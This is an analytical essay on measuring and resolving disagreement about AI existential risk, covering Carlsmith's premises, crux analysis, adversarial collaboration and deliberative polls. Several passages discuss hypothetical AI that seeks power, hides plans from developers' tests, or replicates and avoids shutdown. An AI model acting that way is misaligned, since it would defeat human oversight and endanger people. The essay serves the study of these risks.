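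The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project built on this diagram. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger model, based on a literature review and discussions with experts, and a first software version that accepts probability estimates. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the project's software demonstration used Carlsmith's argument for its "inside view", an estimate based on a detailed account of how events would unfold.

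### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that plan with an understanding of what power would let them do. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. The table gives his 2021 probabilities, those of two reviewers, and the medians of 21 superforecasters whom the firm Good Judgment later recruited.

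| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 30% | 77% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
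| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Total the person or group gave | 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 1% |

The superforecasters' total is lower than Carlsmith's, but they were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises. If he adopted their numbers for those three, his estimate would double to about 10%. If he adopted only their number for disempowerment, it would fall to 0.6%. The superforecasters already think alignment is more likely to be difficult than he does, so a debate about its difficulty would not address why their total is lower. They doubt that failures would cause a trillion dollars of damage, that humanity would then permanently lose control, and that losing control would be as bad as Carlsmith thinks.

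The last two rows don't always match. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He suspected that breaking an argument into many steps biases the result downward, and he thought pessimists' views deserved some deference. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, which need not equal their median total because the median for each premise can come from a different person.

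Carlsmith warned against treating his numbers as precise. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low and high values for all the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

### The 2026 AI Safety Camp map

Anyone who wants to use Carlsmith's chain has to accept his premises as the right ones to ask about. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research projects, tried to avoid this in 2026 by building a tree from statements that nobody could dispute. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, calls the requirement "worldview independence". Every branching point divides the possible worlds into those where something is true and those where it isn't. If *E* is the event a user worries about and *D* is the set of worlds where AI makes *E* more likely, then

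P(*E*) = P(*D*) × P(*E* | *D*) + P(not *D*) × P(*E* | not *D*).

Users choose an event, such as human extinction or the release of a bioweapon, and a period, such as 30 years. They then set the probabilities.

The tree has four branching points. The first separates worlds where AI makes the event more likely from worlds where it doesn't. The second divides the AI-driven worlds by whether most of the danger comes from a single AI or from several. The third divides the single-AI worlds by whether the AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing. A simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power has put in charge of retaliation would not have one. The fourth divides the worlds where the AI has such a model by whether it expects the danger to occur. A misaligned superintelligence might expect it, while an otherwise aligned system that has made a mistake would not. Herrington's team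 had hardly considered such mistakes until they noticed they had been assuming that dangerous AIs must want the danger, and they now think the scenario significantly more likely.

The website's sensitivity analysis calculates how fast the overall probability changes as each estimate changes. Suppose a user gives an 80% chance that AI makes extinction more likely, a 30% chance of extinction if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The total is 25%. Raising the 30% by ten points would add eight points to the total, because that estimate applies in 80% of cases. Raising the 80% by ten points would add only 2.5 points, because the risk in those extra cases rises from 5% to 30%. This user should therefore spend more time on the 30% estimate than on the 80% estimate.

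Users can also enter a range for each number. One setting combines the most extreme values, and the other draws values at random from each range independently and shows the spread of results. Herrington recommends the second, but independence is a strong assumption. If an optimistic mood lowers all of somebody's estimates at once, independent draws will make the total look more certain than it is. Carlsmith had the same problem when he tried random sampling on his own premises.

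### Measuring a crux by swapping premises

The site's crux analysis compares two people by swapping one number at a time. In Herrington's example, A thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if the danger comes from several AIs, and B thinks 15%. If A adopted B's number, A's total would move 2.2 points toward B's. If B adopted A's, B's total would move 2.4 points toward A's. The shifts differ because A thinks there is about a 44% chance that the danger comes from several AIs, and B thinks about 48%.

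Two people can end up further apart on a conclusion when one adopts the other's estimate for a premise. If Carlsmith took the superforecasters' 58% for the difficulty of alignment, his overall estimate would rise to about 7.5%, further from their 1%.

The effects of swapping premises one at a time may not add up to the gap between two people's estimates. Suppose A gives 0.6 to "unintended goals arise" and 0.5 to "disaster if they do", for a total of 30%, while B gives 0.5 and 0.02, for a total of 1%. If A adopts only B's first number, A's total falls to 25%, a drop of 5 percentage points. If A adopts only the second, it falls to 1.2%, a drop of 28.8 points. These drops add up to 33.8 points, but the gap is 29. The sum is 4.8 points too large because the effect of changing one premise depends on the number given to the other, and each calculation keeps A's higher number for the other premise.

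One remedy is to let A adopt both of B's numbers, in each order, and take the average.

| Order of adoption | Drop from first premise | Drop from second premise |
|---|---|---|
| First premise, then second | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Second premise, then first | 0.2 | 28.8 |
| Average | 2.6 | 26.4 |

The averages add up to 29, and the second premise accounts for 26.4 of those points. Each average is a Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among its contributors. Six premises can be swapped in 720 orders, and a computer can easily average over them. For a simple chain, ratios are easier still, because they are the same in any order. A's first number is 1.2 times B's and A's second is 25 times B's, so A's total is 1.2 × 25 = 30 times B's.

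All these methods measure how much a premise contributes to the disagreement, not how easily anyone could settle that premise. A and B might be able to resolve the first premise with an experiment next month but have no idea how to investigate the second.

### Cruxes that have no box

Several of Herrington's readers said that the tree left out the questions they cared about most. One reader's questions were how fast AI would progress, whether current alignment techniques would keep working and whether governments would take extinction risk seriously. Another's were how hard alignment is and whether countries would agree to a strong ban. Both thought it hardly mattered whether the AI has a model of the catastrophe it is causing. Herrington replied that any shared structure will have parts that are "absolutely meaningless to some people and essential to others".

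The omission is a serious problem for crux analysis, even though the tree covers every possible world. A reader who expects a ban will give lower probabilities of catastrophe both for a single AI and for several AIs. If the website compared this reader with someone who expects no ban, it would show differences at several branches and attribute part of the gap to each, although the gap comes from one belief about governments that isn't on the map. Adding that belief would help these two readers, but a tree with every reader's crux would soon be too large for anyone to fill in.

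A different project in 2026 tried to make alignment cruxes exact by stating them in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Its author reduced each open problem to a proposition and declared it as an axiom, because it was an unproved hypothesis. One example was debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue before a judge. The code included proofs that a simple version of debate finds the truth if the judge is right, and that a single error by the judge can certify a falsehood. A reader objected that the second result was trivial, and that a related theorem was only an inequality between whole numbers with variable names taken from debate. The author accepted much of this, including that the theorem's name was misleading.

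The proof assistant Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its axioms, but not that the axioms express what the experts disagree about. Writing the argument in Lean was still somewhat useful. To state corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, as a proposition, the author had to separate the question of whether the system continues to accept correction under pressure from the question of whether anyone has taken control of the process for correcting it.

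### Correlated steps and missing routes

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will assign each premise a probability near 50%. An argument with six premises then comes out at about 1.5% and one with three at 12.5%, whatever the subject. He noted that Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between the two.

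Each of Carlsmith's premises is conditional on the earlier ones, so multiplying their probabilities is mathematically correct. The difficulty is psychological, because people have to imagine that the earlier premises are true and revise their view of the world accordingly. Suppose the world is equally likely to handle AI competently or incompetently, and two failures each have a 10% chance in the competent world and a 90% chance in the incompetent one. Each failure has a 50% probability overall, and multiplying these gives 25%. But if the first failure happens, the world is probably an incompetent one, which raises the probability of the second failure to 82%, so the probability that both happen is actually 41%.

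Soares's overall estimate for Carlsmith's argument was lower when the argument was split into more premises. On a three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. On the six-premise version his quick estimates multiplied to 69%. He took the eight-point difference as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the tendency of extra steps to lower the total.

He also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on many things going wrong, when one could just as well make survival depend on many things going right. For instance, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that this depends on whether humanity needs all three, which is far from certain. A competent field might manage with less time,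 for example. In Carlsmith's view, some arguments have more necessary steps than others, and the skill is in dividing each argument into its natural steps.

Carlsmith seems right that neither a long nor a short chain is neutral. Still, Soares's objection is a good reason to ask people for both a direct estimate and estimates for each step, and to look into any large difference between them, as in Kokotajlo's case.

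A chain can also leave out other routes to the same conclusion. Carlsmith acknowledged that his 5% was a lower bound, because a power-seeking system could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. Somebody might deploy one by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was little incentive to do so. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares thought they mattered more. The 2026 tree avoids this problem by using broad categories that cover every possibility, but they give little detail about how a catastrophe would come about.

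### Maps of people who took no part

Herrington's website includes ready-made worldviews for prominent figures, which an AI system estimated from their public statements. The team warns that the figures haven't endorsed them. These worldviews are convenient for trying out the tool, but a crux analysis of two of them would locate a disagreement between two of the AI's guesses. Someone who publicly puts the risk of extinction below 0.01% has told us very little about the separate probabilities that would produce that number.

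A map built from a person's actual arguments has a better basis. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents a system that extracts probabilistic models from written text, a task that took Carlsmith months by hand. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, did something similar on a larger scale with the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many about AI. Their September 2026 revision covers episodes up to March 2026 and includes 1,943 extracted conclusions about AI's risks and effects, with the premises behind each.

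At each step, a DeepSeek model and an Anthropic Claude model worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their outputs and made the final decision. The models classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that could not both be true. Finally, they separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

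The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. According to the models' analysis, one root of their disagreement is whether AI capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. Another is whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. Four other disagreements depend on the question of how fast capabilities will grow relative to safety measures.

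In the debate on existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of root disagreements and forecasts 26%. Value judgments made up 11%, less than the 17% that Koçak and colleagues would have expected from how often the speakers used them. The pattern was similar in the debate about jobs, where value judgments made up 7%. They had reported in the abstract of the first version of *Why They Disagree* that neither debate involved significant disagreement about moral values. In the debate about AI companions, value judgments made up a third of all disagreements, somewhat more than expected, but that debate was small and the excess was not statistically significant.

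Koçak and colleagues answer the objection that speakers leave their values unstated by noting that the models also filled in unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the recorded value judgments. This helps, but it means that much of the evidence about values consists of premises that language models attributed to the speakers. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the chains with AI-written summaries of the interviews. The check also didn't cover the later sorting of disagreements into types.

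The choice of question may matter even more. Nearly everyone thinks extinction is bad, so a debate about whether it will happen leaves little room for disagreement about values. The study supports the view that optimists and pessimists on existential risk differ mainly in what they expect to happen, but it is much weaker evidence that they would agree on policy if their expectations matched.

Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that two speakers might clear up some of these differences, or discover others, by talking to each other. Sending each guest the map of their own argument would be an easy way to test how accurately the models had represented it.

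### Does mapping improve reasoning?

The experimental evidence on mapping comes largely from teaching. In a 2018 study by Simon Cullen and colleagues, students in a twelve-week university seminar practised mapping the arguments in philosophy papers. They improved considerably more than a comparison group on the logical reasoning questions of the American law school admission test. Assignment to the two groups was not random, and the seminar students also received regular individual feedback, so mapping may explain only part of the difference.

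Better test scores would be a good reason to teach argument mapping, but they don't show whether it helps experts who disagree about AI. Those experts are already practised at following arguments, and their disputes concern premises that can't be marked right or wrong on an exam. A more relevant experiment would randomly assign pairs of experts to discuss a question with or without a map, then ask each expert to state the other's main reason for their view. If mapping helps, the pairs who used a map should be more accurate.

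### The test-case claim as a map

In the imagined Delphi panel, one expert gave a 1% probability to the strong version of the test-case claim, that the AI would hide plans to gain power, and another gave 80%. A simple map splits the claim into two premises, that training produces such plans and that the plans survive the developers' tests. If the second expert gives these premises probabilities of 90% and 89%, their product is about 80%.

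The optimist could have reached 1% in different ways. She might think that training has a 60% chance of producing hidden plans, but that such plans would have only a 1.7% chance of surviving testing. Adopting the pessimist's view of the tests would then raise her estimate to 53%, while adopting his view of training would raise it only to 1.5%. Or she might think that training has only a 1.25% chance of producing hidden plans, but that they would have an 80% chance of surviving testing. Adopting the pessimist's view of the tests would then leave her estimate at about 1%, while adopting his view of training would raise it to 72%. The first optimist should look at research on whether tests can detect deception, and the second at research on what training produces.

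The pessimist might object to treating the two premises as separate, because retraining a system until it passes its developers' tests may teach it to hide its plans. In that case the premises affect each other, and the map needs an arrow from testing back to training. Even with that arrow, hearing the pessimist's estimate gives the optimist no reason to adopt it. They would still have to agree on an experiment whose result could change her mind or his.

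## How adversarial collaboration seeks evidence that would change minds

In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents say in advance how each result of their joint test would change their views. The test can be an experiment or a forecasting question whose answer will be known later.

### Why opponents should choose the test together

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock have all promoted adversarial collaboration, partly because researchers who test their own theories alone may do so in ways that favour those theories. Clark (2022) cites evidence that scientists' prior beliefs affect how they judge research, and that scholars choose methods and analyses that favour their preferred conclusions. An opponent who helps design a study can object to such choices before anyone has seen the results, and will find it harder to dismiss the results afterwards.

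Opponents who have to agree on a test also find out what they dispute. In 2001 Mellers acted as arbiter between Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig. Kahneman had found that people often judge "bank tellers and feminists" to be more common than bank tellers, which is impossible. Hertwig suspected that some people read "and" as adding the two groups together. He proposed two clearer wordings, and he and Kahneman made the same prediction for one of them and different predictions for the other.

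The method works most easily when the test can be run immediately. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), researchers with rival views about politics and stubbornness tested three hypotheses in two studies of 6,181 Americans. Even then, few people abandon their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects described some change of belief, 24% described none, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does.

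Requiring everyone to accept the test has a drawback. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of them.

The Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation, taught a two-person version called double crux in its workshops. Two people who disagree about one claim look for a second claim they also disagree about, such that either would change their mind about the first if they changed their mind about the second. Suppose an optimist expects developers' tests to catch an AI's hidden plans, a pessimist expects the tests to fail, and each would switch sides if wrong about the tests. They can then investigate the tests instead of arguing about AI in general. If only the optimist would switch, the tests are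 her crux but not a double crux.

### The tournament that came first

The largest attempt to get AI experts and generalist forecasters to persuade each other was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast and deliberated in four stages. The organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for sharing persuasive arguments.

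The median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the groups gave similar forecasts where past data was clear, as with global warming, and disagreed about events that had never happened. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

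Critics suggested that this happened because participants had many other questions to answer, discussion within teams tailed off, and some of the experts may not have known the arguments about AI well enough to present them. The institute designed a smaller, more intensive project to test these explanations.

### Eight weeks with 22 people

This project ran in April and May 2023 and produced the 0.1% and 25% estimates that Lohn used in his argument about ignorance. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the paper as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

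The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved them. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

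Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the crux would come true and the probability of catastrophe if it did.

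The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had a reading list on AI risk and three sessions in which they could question experts on the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent programme on the case for scepticism, so the design gave the sceptics more opportunity to change their minds.

After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they were responding to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The project had no comparison group that only followed the news for two months, so the discussions may have contributed little to even this small convergence.

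### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups had not understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different worldviews.

To check whether participants understood each other, researchers asked each of them for the best arguments on both sides. The two groups' summaries mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard for an AI, and sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem. This is moderate evidence that the disagreement was not a simple misunderstanding.

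A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first claim in the concerned group's own list of arguments, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics had learned the individual arguments but may have missed the assumption that catastrophe is the default outcome.

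### Measuring how much a crux matters

A question may be dramatic and still make a poor crux, because almost nobody expects it to come true. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted each change of mind by how likely it was. Their first measure, value of information, is the amount a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to the crux. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the crux, it is

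VOI = P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)),

where *D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). *D* measures how much worse a forecaster should expect to score by saying *q* when the right probability is *p*. The logarithms make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would in percentage points.

Cara, an invented concerned forecaster, gives a crux a 50% chance of coming true. She puts the chance of disaster at 32% if it does and 8% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate is 20%. Using base-10 logarithms, the crux's value of information is 0.021. Learning for certain whether the disaster will happen would have a value of 0.217, so the crux is about 9.5% as informative as certainty.

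The other measure, value of discrimination, is the amount by which two people's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer. Suppose a sceptic, Sam, gives the same crux a 5% chance, with disaster at 2% if it comes true and 0.1% if it doesn't. His overall estimate is about 0.2%, which is 19.8 percentage points below Cara's. If the crux comes true, the gap will be 30 points. If it doesn't, the gap will be 7.9 points. If the true chance is 27.5%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is

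0.275 × 30 + 0.725 × 7.9 = 14.0 points.

The gap shrinks in expectation only because Cara and Sam disagree about how likely the crux is. A consistent forecaster cannot expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, because it should already reflect any expected change. If Sam agreed that the crux had a 50% chance, his overall estimate would be 1.05%, and the gap would be 18.95 points and would be expected to stay there after the answer. Because they disagree, Cara expects Sam's estimate to rise, and Sam expects Cara's to fall. The gap should fall slightly, to 19.0 points, by Cara's 50%, and to 9.0 points by Sam's 5%.

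Rosenberg and colleagues followed the same principle but used a logarithmic measure of the gap instead of percentage points. They also combined the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 19% for Cara and Sam.

### The crux that would close 5% of the gap

The best crux for bringing the groups together was about dangerous capabilities. The question was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do three things: make workable plans to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. For 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, one of the two versions of this question was the best available crux.

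The report works through the forecasts of one pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gave catastrophe a probability of 0.2%, and Yael gave it 22.9%. They put the probability of the crux, that METR finds the capabilities, at 15% and 31.5% respectively. If METR finds them, Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so they would disagree more. If it does not, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Weighting the two outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the crux to remove 5.35% of the disagreement on their logarithmic scale, which they convert to 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the pair. Averaging the gaps directly gives a fall of about 1.0 point.

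Most of the expected agreement comes from concerned people becoming less worried if METR doesn't find the capabilities. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR did find them, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

The table shows median forecasts for this crux and five others. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't necessarily combine to give a group's overall forecast.

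| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
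| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would not be swayed if alignment researchers changed their minds, so the question about those researchers would be expected to push the groups further apart. If the researchers stay worried, which both groups think is more likely, the concerned participants will become more confident and the sceptics will keep their current views.

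Evidence that would persuade one group would often not persuade the other. Apart from their peers' opinions, the concerned group cared most about solutions to alignment, war between major powers and signs of misaligned capabilities. The sceptics cared about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in the real world, such as by swinging an election.

Some popular topics of debate turned out not to be cruxes. More than half of the participants in each group thought faster US growth would not be evidence about the risk either way. The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems. Based on the forecasts in the table, an AI solution to one of them would only slightly change the typical participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

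### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the long run. Both expected AI to outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. A survey then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in average well-being.

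| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Much of the convergence comes from the wider definition. The concerned group thought these outcomes were about five times as likely before 2100 as the sceptics did, compared with over 160 times as likely for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. The longer period accounts for the rest. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems widely.

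Forecasts for the next thousand years show that "sceptic" is a misleading label for some participants. One of these participants wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. However, the forecasts are too speculative to show that the two groups share a detailed picture of the future.

### Why the forecasts barely moved

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that differences in worldview explain much of the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, and the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something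 much more intelligent.

A narrower version of this explanation is that the concerned group trusts arguments with many steps and the sceptics don't. The forecasts about a theoretical solution to alignment fit this version well, since such a solution would cut the median concerned forecast to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Three sceptics also named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the concerned group. But a concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, argued, like Soares, that survival needs a long chain of events too. On that view, both groups distrust long chains and disagree about which outcome needs one.

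Readers of the institute's summary offered other interpretations. One suggested that people who predict a break with history need longer arguments, whether or not they like them, because they have to explain why the break will happen. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests this one is too weak. A third asked whether the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects, because doing so only for AI may mean they are making a special exception for an idea they are attached to. Nobody has tested this, although it would be fairly easy to give both groups multi-step arguments about unrelated topics.

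Motivation could also play a part. One reader argued that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters also have reputations to protect, though moving from 0.1% to 2% would hardly damage them. The project did not measure motives, and its evidence about them is mixed, because mostly the concerned participants moved toward the other side, but often in response to the news.

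Poor cruxes are a real problem, but they explain something different. They can explain why no answer due by 2030 is expected to close much of the gap, and not why eight weeks of argument failed to close it. There is good evidence that some of the questions were flawed:

- A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked what "avoiding being deactivated" meant. A system could manage it by renting space for copies of itself from several cloud providers, or it might have to break into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder.
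- One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put catastrophe at 37% if this happened. In hour-long forecasts, the median was 17%.
- Concerned participants said that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, but several then lowered their forecasts because of the attention policymakers were giving to AI.

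The sceptics' low initial probability also limits how likely any crux is, by their own estimate, to raise it substantially. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently assign more than a 10% chance to later being above 1%.

Differences in worldview seem to best explain what happened during the eight weeks. The participants mostly exchanged arguments they already knew or could summarise, and people who disagree about how much weight such arguments deserve have little reason to change their minds. With 22 participants, though, it is hard to tell whether the cause was worldview or the habits of two professions. The sceptics were mainly forecasters, who are trained to consider how often things have happened before.

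### Trees of questions and help from AI

Participants considered one crux at a time, so their answers could not show how they would react if several surprising things happened together. Cruxes may also overlap. An AI that writes and deploys better AI without permission would probably also do well on METR's tests, so someone who already knew about the first might learn little from the test results.

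Conditional trees are meant to deal with this. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, AI experts help build a tree that starts with an informative question, such as the one about dangerous capabilities. Each answer leads to the question that would then be most informative. If evaluators find dangerous capabilities, the next question might be whether governments restrict the systems. If they find none, it might be whether the tests were any good. But with every further branch, people have to imagine a less familiar world, and Rosenberg and colleagues already had to discard 13 forecasts, 2% of the total, for logical inconsistency.

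AI could reduce the work involved. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute among psychologists about how much members of minorities stand out to observers. In the 2023 project, the organisers moderated about 35 hour-long calls and quickly wrote dozens of questions. A language model could plausibly have checked those questions for ambiguous phrases before anyone answered them. In disputes about AI risk, both sides would need to trust the model, and a participant who suspects AI systems of hiding their goals might reasonably object to using one.

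### A joint experiment on the test-case claim

The optimist who trusts developers' tests still gives the strong version of the test-case claim a 1% probability, and the pessimist gives it 80%. The two could ask researchers to train some models to hide a plan, mix them with ordinary models, and hand them to a team that runs the developers' tests without knowing which are which. The crux is whether the tests miss more than half of the hidden plans.

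Before the experiment, both write down what they expect. She gives a 5% chance that the tests will miss most of the plans. Her probability for the disputed claim would rise to 10% if they did and fall to about 0.5% if they didn't. He gives an 80% chance that the tests will miss most of the plans, and his probability for the claim would rise to 88% if they did and fall to 48% if they didn't. The gap between their probabilities for the claim is now 79 points. It would be 78 points if the tests miss most of the plans and 47.5 if they don't. If the chance of a miss is halfway between their two estimates, the expected gap is about 60 points.

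Comparing their numbers also reveals a disagreement neither had mentioned. Even if the tests work, he would stay at 48%. When she asks why, he says that a plan researchers put into a model may be easier to find than one a much more capable system developed itself. She can accept that and ask what kind of model would be a fair test. If he can describe one that researchers could build, they have a better experiment. Otherwise, they both know before anyone pays for the study that no result available today would bring him close to her view.

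## What deliberative polling shows before and after discussion

Deliberative polling measures how the opinions of a random sample of people change after they learn about a subject and discuss it. Because the sample is random, the results describe a whole population. A joint experiment between two opponents can show whether either should change their mind, but not how many other people share their views.

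### The case against ordinary polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, designed deliberative polling because ordinary polls often record opinions that people have hardly considered. One vote among millions almost never decides anything, so most people have little reason to study a policy before a pollster asks about it, but they usually answer anyway. A deliberative poll estimates what the same public would think if it had good information and time to talk.

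The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran a poll about AI glasses with Meta in November 2025. Before the discussions, only 38% of the 319 American participants could pick out the right definition of a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Yet 87% gave a view on whether AI glasses should decide for themselves when to record.

Fishkin accepts that the method involves a trade-off. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes his "trilemma" between equality, mass participation and careful thought. A referendum offers equality and mass participation but little careful thought. A deliberative poll gives up mass participation and lets a small random sample stand in for everyone else.

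### From first survey to second

The organisers draw a random sample and survey it before anyone sees the briefing material. Participants then receive a briefing that an advisory committee has checked for balance, with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end they take the survey again.

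A control group from the same population completes only the two surveys. Opinions can change between surveys because of the news, so the best estimate of the poll's effect is the change among participants minus the change in the control group.

Fishkin's early polls were face to face. Polls on AI have used video calls with a software moderator that manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet participants and intervenes when someone is uncivil. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether such a moderator can match the effects of meeting in person, which would make much larger polls affordable. More than 90% of participants in the AI glasses poll said the platform gave everyone an opportunity to speak, though 20% thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

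### What the polls on AI found

Meta's first forum on generative AI, in October 2023, was about chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 controls. According to Democracy Technologies, a news site, the groups had 8 to 12 members, and no private company had previously initiated a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its products. A second forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. It had about 900 participants in five countries and about 1,000 controls, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

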